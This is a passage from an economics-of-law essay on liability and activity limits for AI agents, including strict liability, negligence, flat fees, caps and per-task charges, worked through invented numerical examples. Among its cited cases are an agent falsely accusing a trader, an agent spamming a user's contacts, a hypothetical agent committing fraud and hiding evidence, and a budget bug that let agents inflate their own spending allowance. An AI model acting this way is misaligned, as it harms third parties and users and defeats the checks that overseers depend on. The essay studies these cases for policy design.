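The position is different when the victims are the seller's own customers, like Heyneman. Shavell's example is food poisoning at a restaurant. If restaurants are strictly liable, meals cost more and diners buy the right number of them, even if they have no idea how risky the food is. If restaurants pay only when they are negligent, diners bear the remaining risk and choose correctly only if they know how large it is. With no liability, diners need to know the risk at each restaurant. If they know only the average,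 restaurants cannot charge more for better hygiene, so they don't spend more on it.

Users of AI agents are probably in a similar position to those diners, since they may have a rough idea that agents make mistakes but cannot easily compare developers' error rates. This is a good reason to make developers pay for users' own losses.

Polinsky (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in a Market Setting*, argues that even if courts could work out the right output for each firm and treat anything above it as negligent, too many firms would enter the industry and total output would still be too high (reported by Shavell in a footnote). Per-agent spending limits could fail for the same reason, because a user who reaches the limit on one agent can start a second. A price that includes expected harm avoids this problem because it applies to every task, whichever agent does it.

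### The flat-subscription problem

Shavell noticed an exception to his results for sellers. Someone who buys a power mower pays once and then decides how often to mow. If the manufacturer pays for all injuries to careful owners, the price includes the average cost of those injuries, and people buy the right number of mowers. But owners pay nothing extra each time they mow, so they mow too often. If owners bear their own losses and know the risks, they mow the right amount.

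An AI subscription works like the mower. De Chiara and colleagues note that people often need a paid subscription to use advanced AI tools. Suppose the developer in the kettle example takes the $1 of care on every task, pays for all the harm and charges a flat monthly fee. Extra tasks are then free for the user, so the user delegates 100.

| Arrangement | Tasks per month | User's benefit | Cost of care | Expected harm | Net welfare |
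|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays and charges $3 a task | 70 | $455 | $70 | $140 | $245 |
| User is liable for negligence | 90 | $495 | $90 | $180 | $225 |
| Developer pays and charges a flat fee | 100 | $500 | $100 | $200 | $200 |

This is an inference from the model, whose figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much liability rules change subscribers' use of agents. In the model, the flat fee does worse than ordinary negligence because the user does not bear even the $1 cost of care. If an error costs $800 instead of $400, society gains nothing under the flat fee, $45 under negligence and $125 with a price per task.

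Flat fees can also exclude light users. One such user might value the first task at almost $5 and the fiftieth at nothing. At $3 a task, this person would delegate 20 tasks and gain $20 after paying for them. With unlimited use, they would delegate 50 tasks, which would be worth $125 to them but cost the developer $150. No flat fee could both cover that cost and attract this user.

The market may correct part of the problem. The developer has to charge the original user $300 a month for unlimited use to break even, which leaves the user $200 better off. A rival that offered 70 tasks for $210 would leave the user $245 better off and should win the customer. Liability would therefore give developers a reason to limit use themselves or charge by the task. They may still prefer flat fees if customers dislike unpredictable bills or need very different limits. Developers also have no reason to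 limit use to prevent harms they are not liable for, such as lost money under the Product Liability Directive.

### Making careful users safe from claims

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021), a formal paper on dividing liability between users and developers, proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. Under this rule, a careless user pays for the harm and a careless victim gets no compensation. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. The rule goes further than the Product Liability Directive, but it relieves only users who took due care.

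Their model has a user, a victim and a manufacturer. The user must have some control over the robot, even if that only means maintaining it or responding to its warnings. The manufacturer spends an amount r on research, which makes every later use of the robot safer. In the notation used earlier, where x and z are the user's care and activity and y and t are the victim's, society wants to maximise

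b(z) + v(t) − zx − ty − (zt/r)p(x, y)h − r.

The cost of research is counted only once, because the research doesn't have to be repeated for each task. The manufacturer should keep spending on research until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm.

Guerra and colleagues find that their rule leads users and victims to take the right amount of care and the manufacturer to do the right amount of research. It would be hard to get the right amount of research from a negligence rule for manufacturers, because a court can hardly work out how much a company should have done. But their rule does not control how much users do. Careful users owe nothing, so they do too much, as they would under ordinary negligence.

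They solve this with a fee for each use, set at the manufacturer's expected liability:

fee = (t/r)p(x, y)h.

The user then weighs the benefit of each use against the cost of care plus the fee. In the kettle example the fee would be $2 a task, with the same effect as the tax on activity that Shavell mentions. Robots can record how much people use them, so Guerra and colleagues expect competitive manufacturers to price this way. The pricing would also reward safety, because a safer robot would have a lower fee.

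This is their main reason for making the manufacturer pay, rather than the user, when everyone was careful. A manufacturer can pass its costs to users by charging them for how much they use the robot. Users could not easily pass their costs to the manufacturer, because they cannot tell how safe a robot is when they buy it. The manufacturer would also want to keep detailed logs, since it could avoid paying by proving that the user was careless.

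The proposal has gaps. Victims who have no dealings with the user still do too much of their own activity, a problem Guerra and colleagues accept because they consider it less important than research and robot use. They also assume a competitive market and risk-neutral people. No country has adopted the rule, so they call their predictions about it theoretical conjectures.

### Who checks the agent's work

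In the kettle example, the quick look was originally the user's job. If users owe nothing, they may stop looking, and a developer may be unable to replace a person who knows which trader sold the kettle. Each task would then cause $8 of expected harm. A developer that paid for that harm would charge $8 a task, and the user would delegate only 20 tasks. Society would be $20 better off, compared with $245 if a strictly liable user took the quick look.

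De Chiara and colleagues model this trade-off between the user's checks and the developer's investment. An expert, such as a lawyer, chooses between a safe option, like settling a case, and a risky one, like going to trial. The risky option benefits the lawyer but may harm the client by more than the lawyer gains. An AI system recommends one of the two. Its advice is correct when it is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. The lawyer can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations but not all. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but buyers cannot see whether it has done so. A bad outcome also damages the lawyer's reputation, regardless of who compensates the client.

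If the lawyer is liable, the lawyer checks the advice whenever that is worthwhile and decides sensibly whether to go to trial. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, though less than is ideal, and the lawyer's decisions get worse. A lawyer with little reputation to lose then follows every recommendation to go to trial without checking it.

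De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the user liable can be the better policy only if it leads the user to check and the technology is good enough to use but not good enough to trust. Their numerical example assumes that the risky option is harmful 30% of the time and that a check catches 80% of hallucinations. Applying their formulas to those figures shows that user liability gives the better outcome when the existing technology is reliable between about 14% and 65% of the time. Below that range nobody uses the system, and above it the developer should be liable. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves. This supports interface's idea of moving liability to developers, although interface would move it when users lose control, whereas De Chiara and colleagues would move it when users' checks are no longer worth having.

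One compromise is to make the developer liable only if the user checked. In the model, this leads users to check too much, sometimes purely to avoid liability, and a court needs proof that the check took place. Another solution is to let buyers see how reliable each system is. Developers could then charge more for better systems, and making users liable would lead developers to invest the right amount and users to check the right amount. Good public testing of agents would therefore weaken the case for relieving users of liability.

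The model assumes that the user or the developer can always pay in full. It also has a single developer and a user who makes only one decision, so it cannot show whether relieving users would lead them to delegate too much.

The kettle example suggests how the two problems might change together. The quick look prevents three-quarters of errors, so at $400 an error it is worth $1 only while the unaided agent makes more than one error in 300 tasks. Suppose the agent improves to one error in 300 and users stop looking. Each task then does about $1.33 of expected harm, and a flat subscription costs society only about $9 a month more than a price per task. Relieving users of liability would then do little damage. The damage would grow again if users trusted better agents with larger purchases and more sensitive messages, because each remaining error would cost more.

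## The case for leaving activity to liability law

In the kettle example, strict liability leads the user to delegate 70 tasks without any court or legislature knowing that 70 is the best number. If liability can lead users to the best number of tasks for agents in general, caps are unnecessary, and a cap at the wrong level would only do harm.

Negligence governs most accidents, which is an obstacle to leaving activity to liability law. Supporters of that approach must either extend strict liability or show that negligence can control activity after all, and legal scholars have tried both.

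### Strict liability for common activities

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American accident law, reserves strict liability for activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not "of common usage". Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts the danger test but argues that courts should drop the common-usage test.

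An activity is common if a large fraction of a community does it, as with driving, or if it is pervasive, as with a single gas company's pipelines. Courts have classed running a dam, spraying pesticides and transporting hazardous substances as common. Using AI agents would probably also count as common once enough people did it.

Shavell thinks the common-usage test rests on a logical error. Whether strict liability improves one person's behaviour depends on that person and the potential victims, not on how many other people do the same thing. A blasting firm compares the cost of training its staff with the damages that training would save, whether it has no competitors or a thousand.

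The test also exempts activities from strict liability just when the exemption costs society most. In the kettle example, society loses $20 a month if the user faces negligence instead of strict liability. With a million such users, the loss is $20 million a month, but strict liability is unavailable because the activity is now common. Shavell remarks that even the reverse rule would be better, since it would exempt the few people who keep poisonous snakes instead of the many who drive near cyclists.

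No other country seems to have this restriction. Shavell did not find it in English law or in the civil codes of many other countries. France's leading case on strict liability, from 1930, concerned a delivery truck. He concludes that the advisers who drafted the first American Restatement, published in 1938, invented the restriction.

Strict liability also gives people a reason to take precautions that courts cannot observe. A hunter who saw hikers in the morning and later fires at a distant deer may escape a finding of negligence because no court will learn that he saw them. Under strict liability he pays for any injury anyway, so he has a reason to act on what he knows. A user who has seen an agent confuse two similar names and then sends it to chase a refund is in a similar position.

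But parts of this argument fit agents badly. The danger test concerns physical harm, and an agent that costs a trader $400 in orders causes none. Most shopping agents would therefore stay under negligence rules even if courts took Shavell's advice, unless a legislature extended strict liability to lost money. Shavell also plays down the risk that compensation will make victims careless, arguing that people who might be killed or injured will protect themselves anyway, but he accepts that this reasoning does not apply when only property is at risk. A restaurant that could recover its losses on every false booking might do little to screen them out.

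### Users who answer for their agents

Agency law, the rules on when one person answers for what another does, offers another route to a similar result. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) note that liability often depends on intent. Software has no intentions in the human sense, so people who act through it might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable behaviour, and make the people and companies behind them responsible for meeting those standards. They want the law to regulate the risks these people and companies create, including by "their choices to use AI in the first place", which are decisions about activity.

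A user is then in the position of a principal, like an employer or a client. Principals cannot get out of a contract by saying they did not know what their agent was doing, so on this view Heyneman would have had no defence against the organisers in Davos. A firm also cannot lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with software.

How well liability controls activity depends on whose conduct the court examines. If the court asks whether a human assistant who publicly accused the wrong trader would have been careless, the answer will nearly always be yes, so the user pays for every such error, including the one in 200 that gets past a quick look. This is nominally a negligence test, but it works as strict liability for the user, who therefore stops at 70 tasks. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that many proposals that seem to favour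 negligence work this way.

If the court examines the user's supervision instead, a user who took the quick look pays nothing and delegates 90 tasks. Ayres and Balkin leave room for both approaches. For defamation, they ask only that a person who writes a prompt and decides whether to publish the result take reasonable care. They add that users may one day be able to rely on some models without checking.

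Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, doubts that agency law can do so much. Employers are liable only for wrongs within the scope of the employee's job. He imagines an agent that is buying supplies for a party, strikes up an unrelated conversation and defrauds the other person. The fraud has nothing to do with the party, so courts would have to stretch the rule for employers a long way to hold the user liable. The accusation in the kettle example is an easier case because the agent made it while pursuing the refund. It is harder to say whether OpenClaw was acting within its job when it spammed Boyd's contacts. Users who are not liable for an agent's strangest errors have no reason to consider them when deciding how much to delegate.

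In an example from *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence. Even a careful user would neither prevent the fraud nor notice it. Weil, a law professor, helped design a Rhode Island bill for such cases. It would make the developer pay if the conduct would be a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. Innocent users would owe nothing, so the bill would restrain how much they delegate only if developers passed the cost on in the price of each task.

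### Whether negligence can reach the decision to deploy

Weil supports strict liability because, like Shavell, he thinks courts applying negligence examine how someone drove but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have sufficed instead of an SUV. He expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, checking whether a company followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built the system at all.

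Weil goes further in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. He argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If no precaution would have prevented the harm, a court cannot fault the developer for failing to take one, and "negligence doctrine has no purchase". A developer could then release one dangerous system after another without being liable for negligence, as long as it released each one carefully.

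Under strict liability, the developer would pay for these failures too. Another advantage, according to Weil, is that nobody has to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, since damages rise with the actual harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out model legislation that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophes.

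Ramakrishnan first replies that one can describe the release of a risky model either as too much activity, where the activity is releasing models, or as too little care in the business of developing them. He finds the second description more natural, and under it the decision to release is an ordinary matter for a negligence court.

Even if judges do call it an activity, he continues, they can still find it negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania court wrote that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid wrote that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk to others, "it should not be played there at all".

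Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes keep such questions from a jury, partly out of respect for social norms. People tolerate a driver who takes a longer route to the shop because it is prettier, but he doubts that they would tolerate a company that released a dangerous system on the grounds that nobody could have predicted what it would do. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, so they would not hear about the economists' distinction.

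Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers who had used the defence that Weil's argument seems to offer them, and found none. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after an OpenAI chatbot allegedly encouraged him, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that called its model's dangerous behaviour unavoidable would risk punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish reckless conduct.

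The missing defence is weak evidence, because these lawsuits are among the first of their kind. The older cases matter more, but they concern things that perhaps nobody should do at all, such as selling a certain drug or playing cricket on a certain ground. A user who delegates 90 tasks instead of 70 does nothing that a court would forbid, and the ninetieth task looks like the first. Ramakrishnan himself says that few judges, if any, would let a jury hold a driver liable for choosing the scenic route. Negligence therefore probably applies to a developer that releases a reckless agent, and perhaps to a user who gives an agent a job it should never have had, but it is much harder to apply to people who do too much of something acceptable.

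### Benefits that go to other people

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes those who carry out an activity pay for all of its harm even when other people receive some of its benefits. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. A strictly liable developer would pay for the theft, although the model only taught well. A developer that pays whenever someone misuses information about the safe dose of a medicine will also make its model refuse such questions too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the information was unjustified. He thinks liability has probably driven some useful products, such as vaccines, off the market.

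The kettle example can include such a benefit. Suppose that the agent reports misleading listings as it shops, and that each task is therefore worth e dollars to later shoppers. The best number of tasks now satisfies

10 − 0.1z = 3 − e.

Users still delegate 70 tasks under strict liability and 90 under negligence, because they do not receive e. The table compares each rule with the best outcome.

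| Benefit to others per task | Best number of tasks | Monthly loss under strict liability | Monthly loss under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 70 | $0 | $20 |
| $0.50 | 75 | $1.25 | $11.25 |
| $1 | 80 | $5 | $5 |
| $2 | 90 | $20 | $0 |

Negligence and strict liability do equally badly at $1, half the $2 of harm expected from a task done with care. Negligence does better above $1, and strict liability does better below it.

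Shavell agrees that strict liability alone discourages such activities too much, but he would correct this with a subsidy. In his example, a blasting job does $5,000 of harm and brings the community $1,000 of benefits, so the firm should pay a net $4,000. It pays $5,000 under strict liability and nothing under negligence. Adding a $1,000 subsidy to strict liability brings the net payment to $4,000. Negligence leads to the right payment only if the outside benefit equals the harm, as in the last row of the table.

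Ramakrishnan replies that somebody would have to measure the benefits, which is difficult even for cars and more so for models whose uses nobody can list. A general subsidy would also not change how a developer wants its model to handle a particular request. Suppose a user asks for code that an attacker could misuse, but probably wants it for something harmless. The developer avoids the risk of paying damages if the model refuses, and it receives the subsidy either way. Only a subsidy for providing that capability in those circumstances would help, and he does not expect any legislature to write one. Until one exists, he thinks courts should be reluctant to impose strict liability on activities that benefit outsiders.

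This objection is strong for general-purpose models but weaker for an agent that makes purchases, because most of the benefit goes to the user and the shop, and because a subsidy per task would be much simpler than one for each type of answer. The case for strict liability may therefore depend on what the AI does. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes calls for across-the-board strict liability as a siren song. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, favours strict liability for financial and legal AI when the failure is one of execution, which would presumably include paying the wrong person.

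Another compromise would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. The abilities to attack a power grid, find flaws in sophisticated code and find flaws in simple code differ mainly in how much risk they create, which negligence already takes into account. He adds that dangerous capabilities will become harder to call uncommon as more developers offer them. Shavell sees that as a reason to abolish the common-usage test.

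Ramakrishnan would instead make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something closely resembling an intentional tort or a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A false public accusation of fraud might qualify. If developers usually lost such cases, they would have to recover the cost from their customers, and negligence liability would begin to affect activity as strict liability does.

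### Activity as whatever courts leave out

The dispute over what counts as care and what counts as activity level predates AI. In *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, Dari Mattiacci describes a man who cycles home from work and can take either a long, safe cycle track or a short, dangerous route along the highway. If he often takes the highway, he could be said to do too much of a risky activity, or to take too little care, since the track is a slower but safer option. The number of trains run between two cities can be described in the same two ways. Doing less of anything risky lowers expected harm but gives up some benefit, which fits the usual definition of care.

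Dari Mattiacci therefore defines the terms by what courts do. Care consists of the precautions a court examines when it decides whether somebody was negligent, and activity consists of the precautions it leaves out. Negligence then does not control activity, by definition. He argues that courts leave some precautions out because examining them is expensive. A court should ignore a precaution if it would cost a lot to verify and would prevent little harm. As verification becomes cheaper, courts can examine more precautions, and less of what people do counts as activity.

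The legal scholar Stephen Gilles argued in 1992 that American courts already regulate activity more than economists had recognised. As Dari Mattiacci recounts, Gilles thought courts could do this through general rules about which activities are reasonable, and when, where and how much people may do them, so that a judge need not weigh the merits of every trip. But courts do sometimes weigh the merits of an activity directly. In an American case from 1871, a train killed a man who had gone onto the line to save a child. The jury found that he had not been negligent, though Dari Mattiacci notes that the decision would have been different if he had been trying to save a kitten.

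For agents, software logs make many more precautions easy to verify. A log can show whether the user set a spending limit, which shops the agent could use and whether anybody approved a payment. A court could then consider whether a careful user would have run the agent without a cap, and on Dari Mattiacci's definition the cap would become a form of care. After a few such cases, judges might settle on a general rule, for instance that nobody should let an agent sign a contract worth more than $1,000 without approving it, which would in effect be a confirmation threshold. Leaving activity to liability law may therefore still produce limits, but judges would write them after accidents have happened.

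The total number of tasks is harder to deal with, because redefining activity does not help a court determine what each task was worth to the user.

Dari Mattiacci's model suggests that when everyone has been careful, the remaining harm should fall on the party whose behaviour affects accidents more and whose precautions are harder for a court to verify. A trader can do almost nothing to stop somebody else's agent from confusing two names, which favours strict liability for users or developers. Logs weaken this case slightly because they make a user's precautions easier to check.

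### When the injurer cannot pay

Strict liability can control activity only if injurers can pay for the harm they do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is considerably more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose the safer release, because it might avoid liability altogether by showing that it had been careful.

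A second example of his lets us check how strong that reason is. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes, and a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage. In the table, the developer's expected cost under strict liability is the price of the programme plus $5 billion times the chance of losing it.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
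|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under a negligence rule, if courts treat the advanced programme as due care, a developer that adopts it pays $50 million and owes nothing after a catastrophe. This is less than the $60 million it faces with the basic programme, so the negligence rule improves safety. The comprehensive programme is best for society, but if courts require it, the developer does better to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes. On his figures, the incentive is large enough only for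 the advanced one, unless the developer also fears for its reputation or its managers have their own reasons to fear bankruptcy.

Neither rule does much to limit how many such models the developer releases, because even under strict liability the developer would pay at most 2.5 cents for each dollar of harm.

Ordinary users can run out of money too, as Heyneman did. Suppose again that an error by the kettle agent costs a stranger $1,200, so the best number of tasks is 30, but the stranger can collect only $400 from the user. A strictly liable user still delegates 70 tasks, and society loses $35 a month overall, so even a ban would be better.

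Compulsory insurance could solve part of this problem. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages to address uninsurable risks.

Insurance might also correct users' mistakes about risk. Under strict liability, a user delegates 70 tasks only if they know how often the agent goes wrong. If a checked task fails once in 200 times but the user believes it fails once in 1,000, they expect to pay 40 cents a task in damages and delegate 86 tasks. An insurer that handles many claims should have a better estimate, and it could charge a premium for each task. Shavell notes that car insurance premiums often reflect the number of miles driven.

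However, insurers would need good information about agents' errors, and liability may make that information scarcer. Ramakrishnan warns that developers have a reason not to investigate the risks of their models, because victims can use the findings against them in court. Strict liability would only partly remove this reason, since evidence that a company knew about a danger could still lead to punitive damages.

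Insurers can also pay only so much. The Future of Life Institute argues for its model legislation on the grounds that one failure could do more damage than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". If that is true, strict liability cannot make a developer pay for all the harm its decisions cause, with or without insurance. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate for the most advanced AI, and that governments urgently need rules that apply before anyone is harmed.

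## The case for limiting how much agents do

A cap on tasks applies before any harm occurs, and it can do some good even if it isn't set at the best number. Under negligence, the careful user in the kettle example delegates 90 tasks a month, 20 more than is ideal, which costs society $20. A cap of 70 would save the whole $20, a cap of 60 or 80 would save $15, and a cap of 50 would do no worse than no cap. If an error costs $800, every cap between 10 and 90 is better than no cap. When the harm is greater, a legislature or platform that cannot see what each task is worth to the user can therefore miss the best number by more and still do some good.

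This calculation assumes that users are careful and all need about the same number of tasks. Caps do much worse when users are careless and somewhat worse when their needs differ.

### What each control changes

Suppose a shop's checkout page fails to confirm an $80 purchase and the agent keeps trying, paying 40 times in a month. A $100 per-transaction cap allows every payment, for a total of $3,200. A $500 monthly spending limit stops the agent after six payments, at $480, because a seventh would bring the total to $560.

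| Control | What it changes in the model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction cap | The largest h from one payment | Many small payments |
| Spending limit | The total paid, and roughly z | Messages and other free actions |
| Scope restriction | z falls to zero for some kinds of task | Errors in the permitted kinds |
| Confirmation threshold | x rises and p falls above the threshold | Anything below the threshold |

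Under a per-transaction cap of c dollars, z payments can cost up to zc dollars, so the total has no fixed bound unless something else limits z. A monthly limit of L dollars keeps the monthly total from exceeding L, whether the agent fails once in 200 payments or every time. But a spending limit controls the number of tasks only crudely, since $500 buys twelve kettles at $40 each or 500 items at $1 each.

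The bound also depends on software that checks the limit before it commits the money. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and describes a way to cap what agents spend on calls to AI models. Before each call, the program sets aside an upper estimate of the cost and refuses the call if that amount would break the cap. Spending can still exceed the cap if the estimate is too low. Agents that pass work to other agents need a further safeguard. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, an agent that hands over work must give up part of its budget, so that two agents cannot spend the same allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its budget by giving work away.

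A scope restriction is a ban on certain kinds of task, so the test for a ban applies to each kind separately. When harm comes mainly from one kind of action, blocking that action is much better than limiting all tasks. If all the harm in the kettle example came from the one task in ten that ends in a public message, each of those tasks would carry $20 of expected harm even after a quick look, and no task is worth more than $10 to the user. If the agent could not post in public, the user could delegate the other 90 useful tasks with no risk to strangers and gain $450 a month, compared with $245 under the best cap on all tasks.

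A confirmation threshold mainly makes users more careful. If a user who never checks tasks has to approve each one, and does so attentively, the number of tasks falls from 100 to 90 because each now takes a dollar's worth of attention, and a net loss to society of $300 becomes a gain of $225. Whether people actually read what they approve is a separate question. A threshold saves attention by exempting tasks that aren't worth checking. A quick look costs $1 and prevents an error in 1.5% of tasks, so it pays only when an error would cost more than about $67. But a threshold based on purchase price can easily miss tasks that matter, such as sending a false accusation of fraud, which costs nothing.

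Strictly speaking, then, only spending limits and scope restrictions are limits on activity.

### Caps on careless users

A cap does not make users careful. A user who is not liable for harm to strangers and never checks what the agent is doing will still not check under a cap of 70 tasks, and will delegate all 70. Those tasks give the user $455 of benefit and cause $560 of expected harm, so society would be $105 better off with a ban.

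| Cap on tasks | Net welfare if the user takes a quick look | Net welfare if the user never looks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $225 | −$300 |
| 70 | $245 | −$105 |
| 40 | $200 | $0 |
| 20 | $120 | $20 |

The best cap for the careless user is 20, which yields $20. The best single cap for one careful and one careless user is 45, which yields $202.50 in total. If both had to take the quick look, a cap of 70 would yield $490 in total. Caps therefore work best alongside a rule that makes people careful, such as negligence.

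Another solution is to let careful users do more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, expresses the harmful output of agents across an economy as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the total amount of work that agents do, s is the share that people verify and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions. Firms leave work unchecked when a check costs more than they stand to lose themselves, and other people bear the rest of the risk. On this account, the volume to worry about is the unverified part, (1 − s)L. The kettle example is less optimistic about verification, since an error gets past the quick look once in 200 tasks.

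A limit could take account of care by counting expected harm instead of tasks. Suppose each user may cause $140 of expected harm a month, and that a checked task counts as $2 and an unchecked one as $8. A user who checks every task can delegate 70 for a net gain of $385, while a user who checks none can delegate only 17 for a net gain of about $156. The user therefore has a reason to check, and one limit produces both the right care and the right number of tasks. But someone must know the error rates with and without checking, and have a record of which tasks the user checked.

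*Insuring Every Action* (2026) compares a fixed cap with a budget of this kind in a simulation of a customer service agent. The agent handles five situations: a routine refund, a refund with signs of fraud, a small coupon, a change of address and a request to delete an account. With no restrictions, the average loss was $302. A fixed cap left the agent with 75% of its normal authority but reduced the loss only to $287. A risk budget of 700 units left it with slightly more authority, 77%, and cut the loss to $147. A budget of 400 units left it with 63% and cut the loss to $52.

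The fixed cap may have done so little because a limit on amounts cannot stop an agent from wrongly deleting an account. The tightest budget, 100 units, reduced the loss to $13 but left the agent only a fifth of its authority. These results come from five invented situations with losses that the researchers chose, and a real agent's risks are harder to score. The results still suggest that a cap can restrict an agent considerably without preventing much harm.

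### Caps or charges

If the aim is to reduce 90 tasks to 70, a charge of $2 a task would work as well as a cap. Economists have long debated this choice for pollution, where a government can limit or tax emissions. Weitzman (1974) begins *Prices vs. Quantities* by pointing out that the two methods are equivalent for a regulator with perfect knowledge, who could announce either the best quantity or the price that leads to it. One method can be better than the other only because regulators are uncertain.

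The lighter user from the flat-fee example, whose marginal benefit is 5 − 0.1z, should delegate 20 tasks but delegates 40 under negligence. Each user delegates 20 tasks too many, which wastes $20 per user.

| Rule | First user's tasks | Lighter user's tasks | Combined net welfare | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence alone | 90 | 40 | $225 | $40 |
| Negligence and a cap of 70 each | 70 | 40 | $245 | $20 |
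| Negligence and a cap of 20 each | 20 | 20 | $140 | $125 |
| Negligence and a charge of $2 a task | 70 | 20 | $265 | $0 |

The cap of 70 does not affect the lighter user, and a cap low enough to affect that user would stop the first user from delegating many valuable tasks. The charge works for both because each user compares it with what the next task is worth. Separate caps of 70 and 20 would also work, but someone would have to know which user was which. As Weitzman shows, the advantage of prices grows with the number of independent producers, and agents have many users with very different needs.

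Tradable limits would combine the two methods. If the two users had permits for 90 tasks between them and could trade, the heavier user would end up with 70 and the lighter user with 20, at $2 a permit. However, *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that tradable limits are never the most efficient method under uncertainty when the benefits of controlling each good are independent. The benefits would be independent here if the two users' agents harmed unrelated traders in proportion to the number of tasks.

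### When harm rises steeply

A charge does not always win. In Weitzman's model, the regulator controls something desirable, such as clean air. For agents, the desirable thing is restraint: each task that a user forgoes spares strangers some expected harm but costs the user the value of the task. The advantage of a charge over a fixed quantity is then

Δ = (σ² / 2C″²)(B″ + C″).

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about what a task is worth to the user. C″ is how quickly that value falls as the user delegates more, which is 10 cents per task in the kettle example. B″ is zero if every task does the same expected harm, and more negative the faster the harm from each extra task rises. A charge is better than a fixed quantity when Δ is positive and worse when Δ is negative. The formula is exact when the marginal curves are straight lines and the two kinds of uncertainty are unrelated.

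In the kettle example, every task done with care causes $2 of expected harm, so B″ is zero and Weitzman's formula must favor the charge. But the formula assumes that the regulator orders an exact quantity, whereas a cap only sets a maximum. If the regulator ordered both users to delegate exactly 45 tasks, the waste would be $62.50, compared with $20 under the cap of 70. So a cap is less wasteful than the formula suggests when some users want to delegate very little.

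A restaurant with one telephone line is a different case. Suppose an agent's first 60 calls a month cause no trouble, but each later call does 20 cents more harm than the one before because it blocks customers trying to book. The seventieth call then does $2 of harm and the eightieth does $4. Suppose also the regulator does not know whether the user's marginal benefit is 11 − 0.1z or 9 − 0.1z, where z is the number of calls. If care costs $1 per call, the best number of calls is about 73 in the first case and 67 in the second. A charge of $2 per call leads the user to make 80 calls in the first case and 60 in the second, wasting about $6.70 either way. A cap of 70 wastes about $1.70. The cap does better because, under a charge, a small mistake about the user's behaviour leads to a large change in harm.

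Weitzman suspects that prices go disastrously wrong more often than quantities do, and that planners who are unsure of the curves will often prefer quantities as the more conservative method. But Shavell notes in a footnote to his survey that this result assumes a fixed tax rate. If the rate can rise with the quantity, he argues, taxes are better. In the restaurant example, a charge that was zero for the first 60 calls and then rose by 20 cents a call would lead the user to the best number in both cases.

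Such a charge would be hard to run if many agents were calling the same restaurant, because the harm from one call would depend on how many others were calling. The restaurant could more easily refuse agents after the tenth booking of the evening. That would cap what all users' agents do together, which is what matters to the restaurant. A cap on each user would not control the total, since more users could join.

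### When nobody can work out the charge

A wrong estimate of the error rate distorts a cap as much as a charge if the regulator uses that estimate to set either one. A $2 charge relies on an estimate of one error in 200 tasks. A regulator who expected only one error in 1,000 would set the charge at 40 cents or the cap at 86 tasks, and the user would delegate 86 tasks either way. Weitzman finds that this kind of uncertainty hurts both methods equally, provided it is unrelated to what tasks are worth to users.

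The people who value delegation most may be those who give agents the largest jobs, where errors do the most damage. They would pay a flat charge and carry on, whereas a cap would stop them. A footnote in Weitzman's paper shows that this pattern favours limits on quantity, such as caps, over charges. A spending limit also guarantees a maximum loss from payments. A calculation of averages leaves out this benefit, which matters to someone who could not survive a very bad month.

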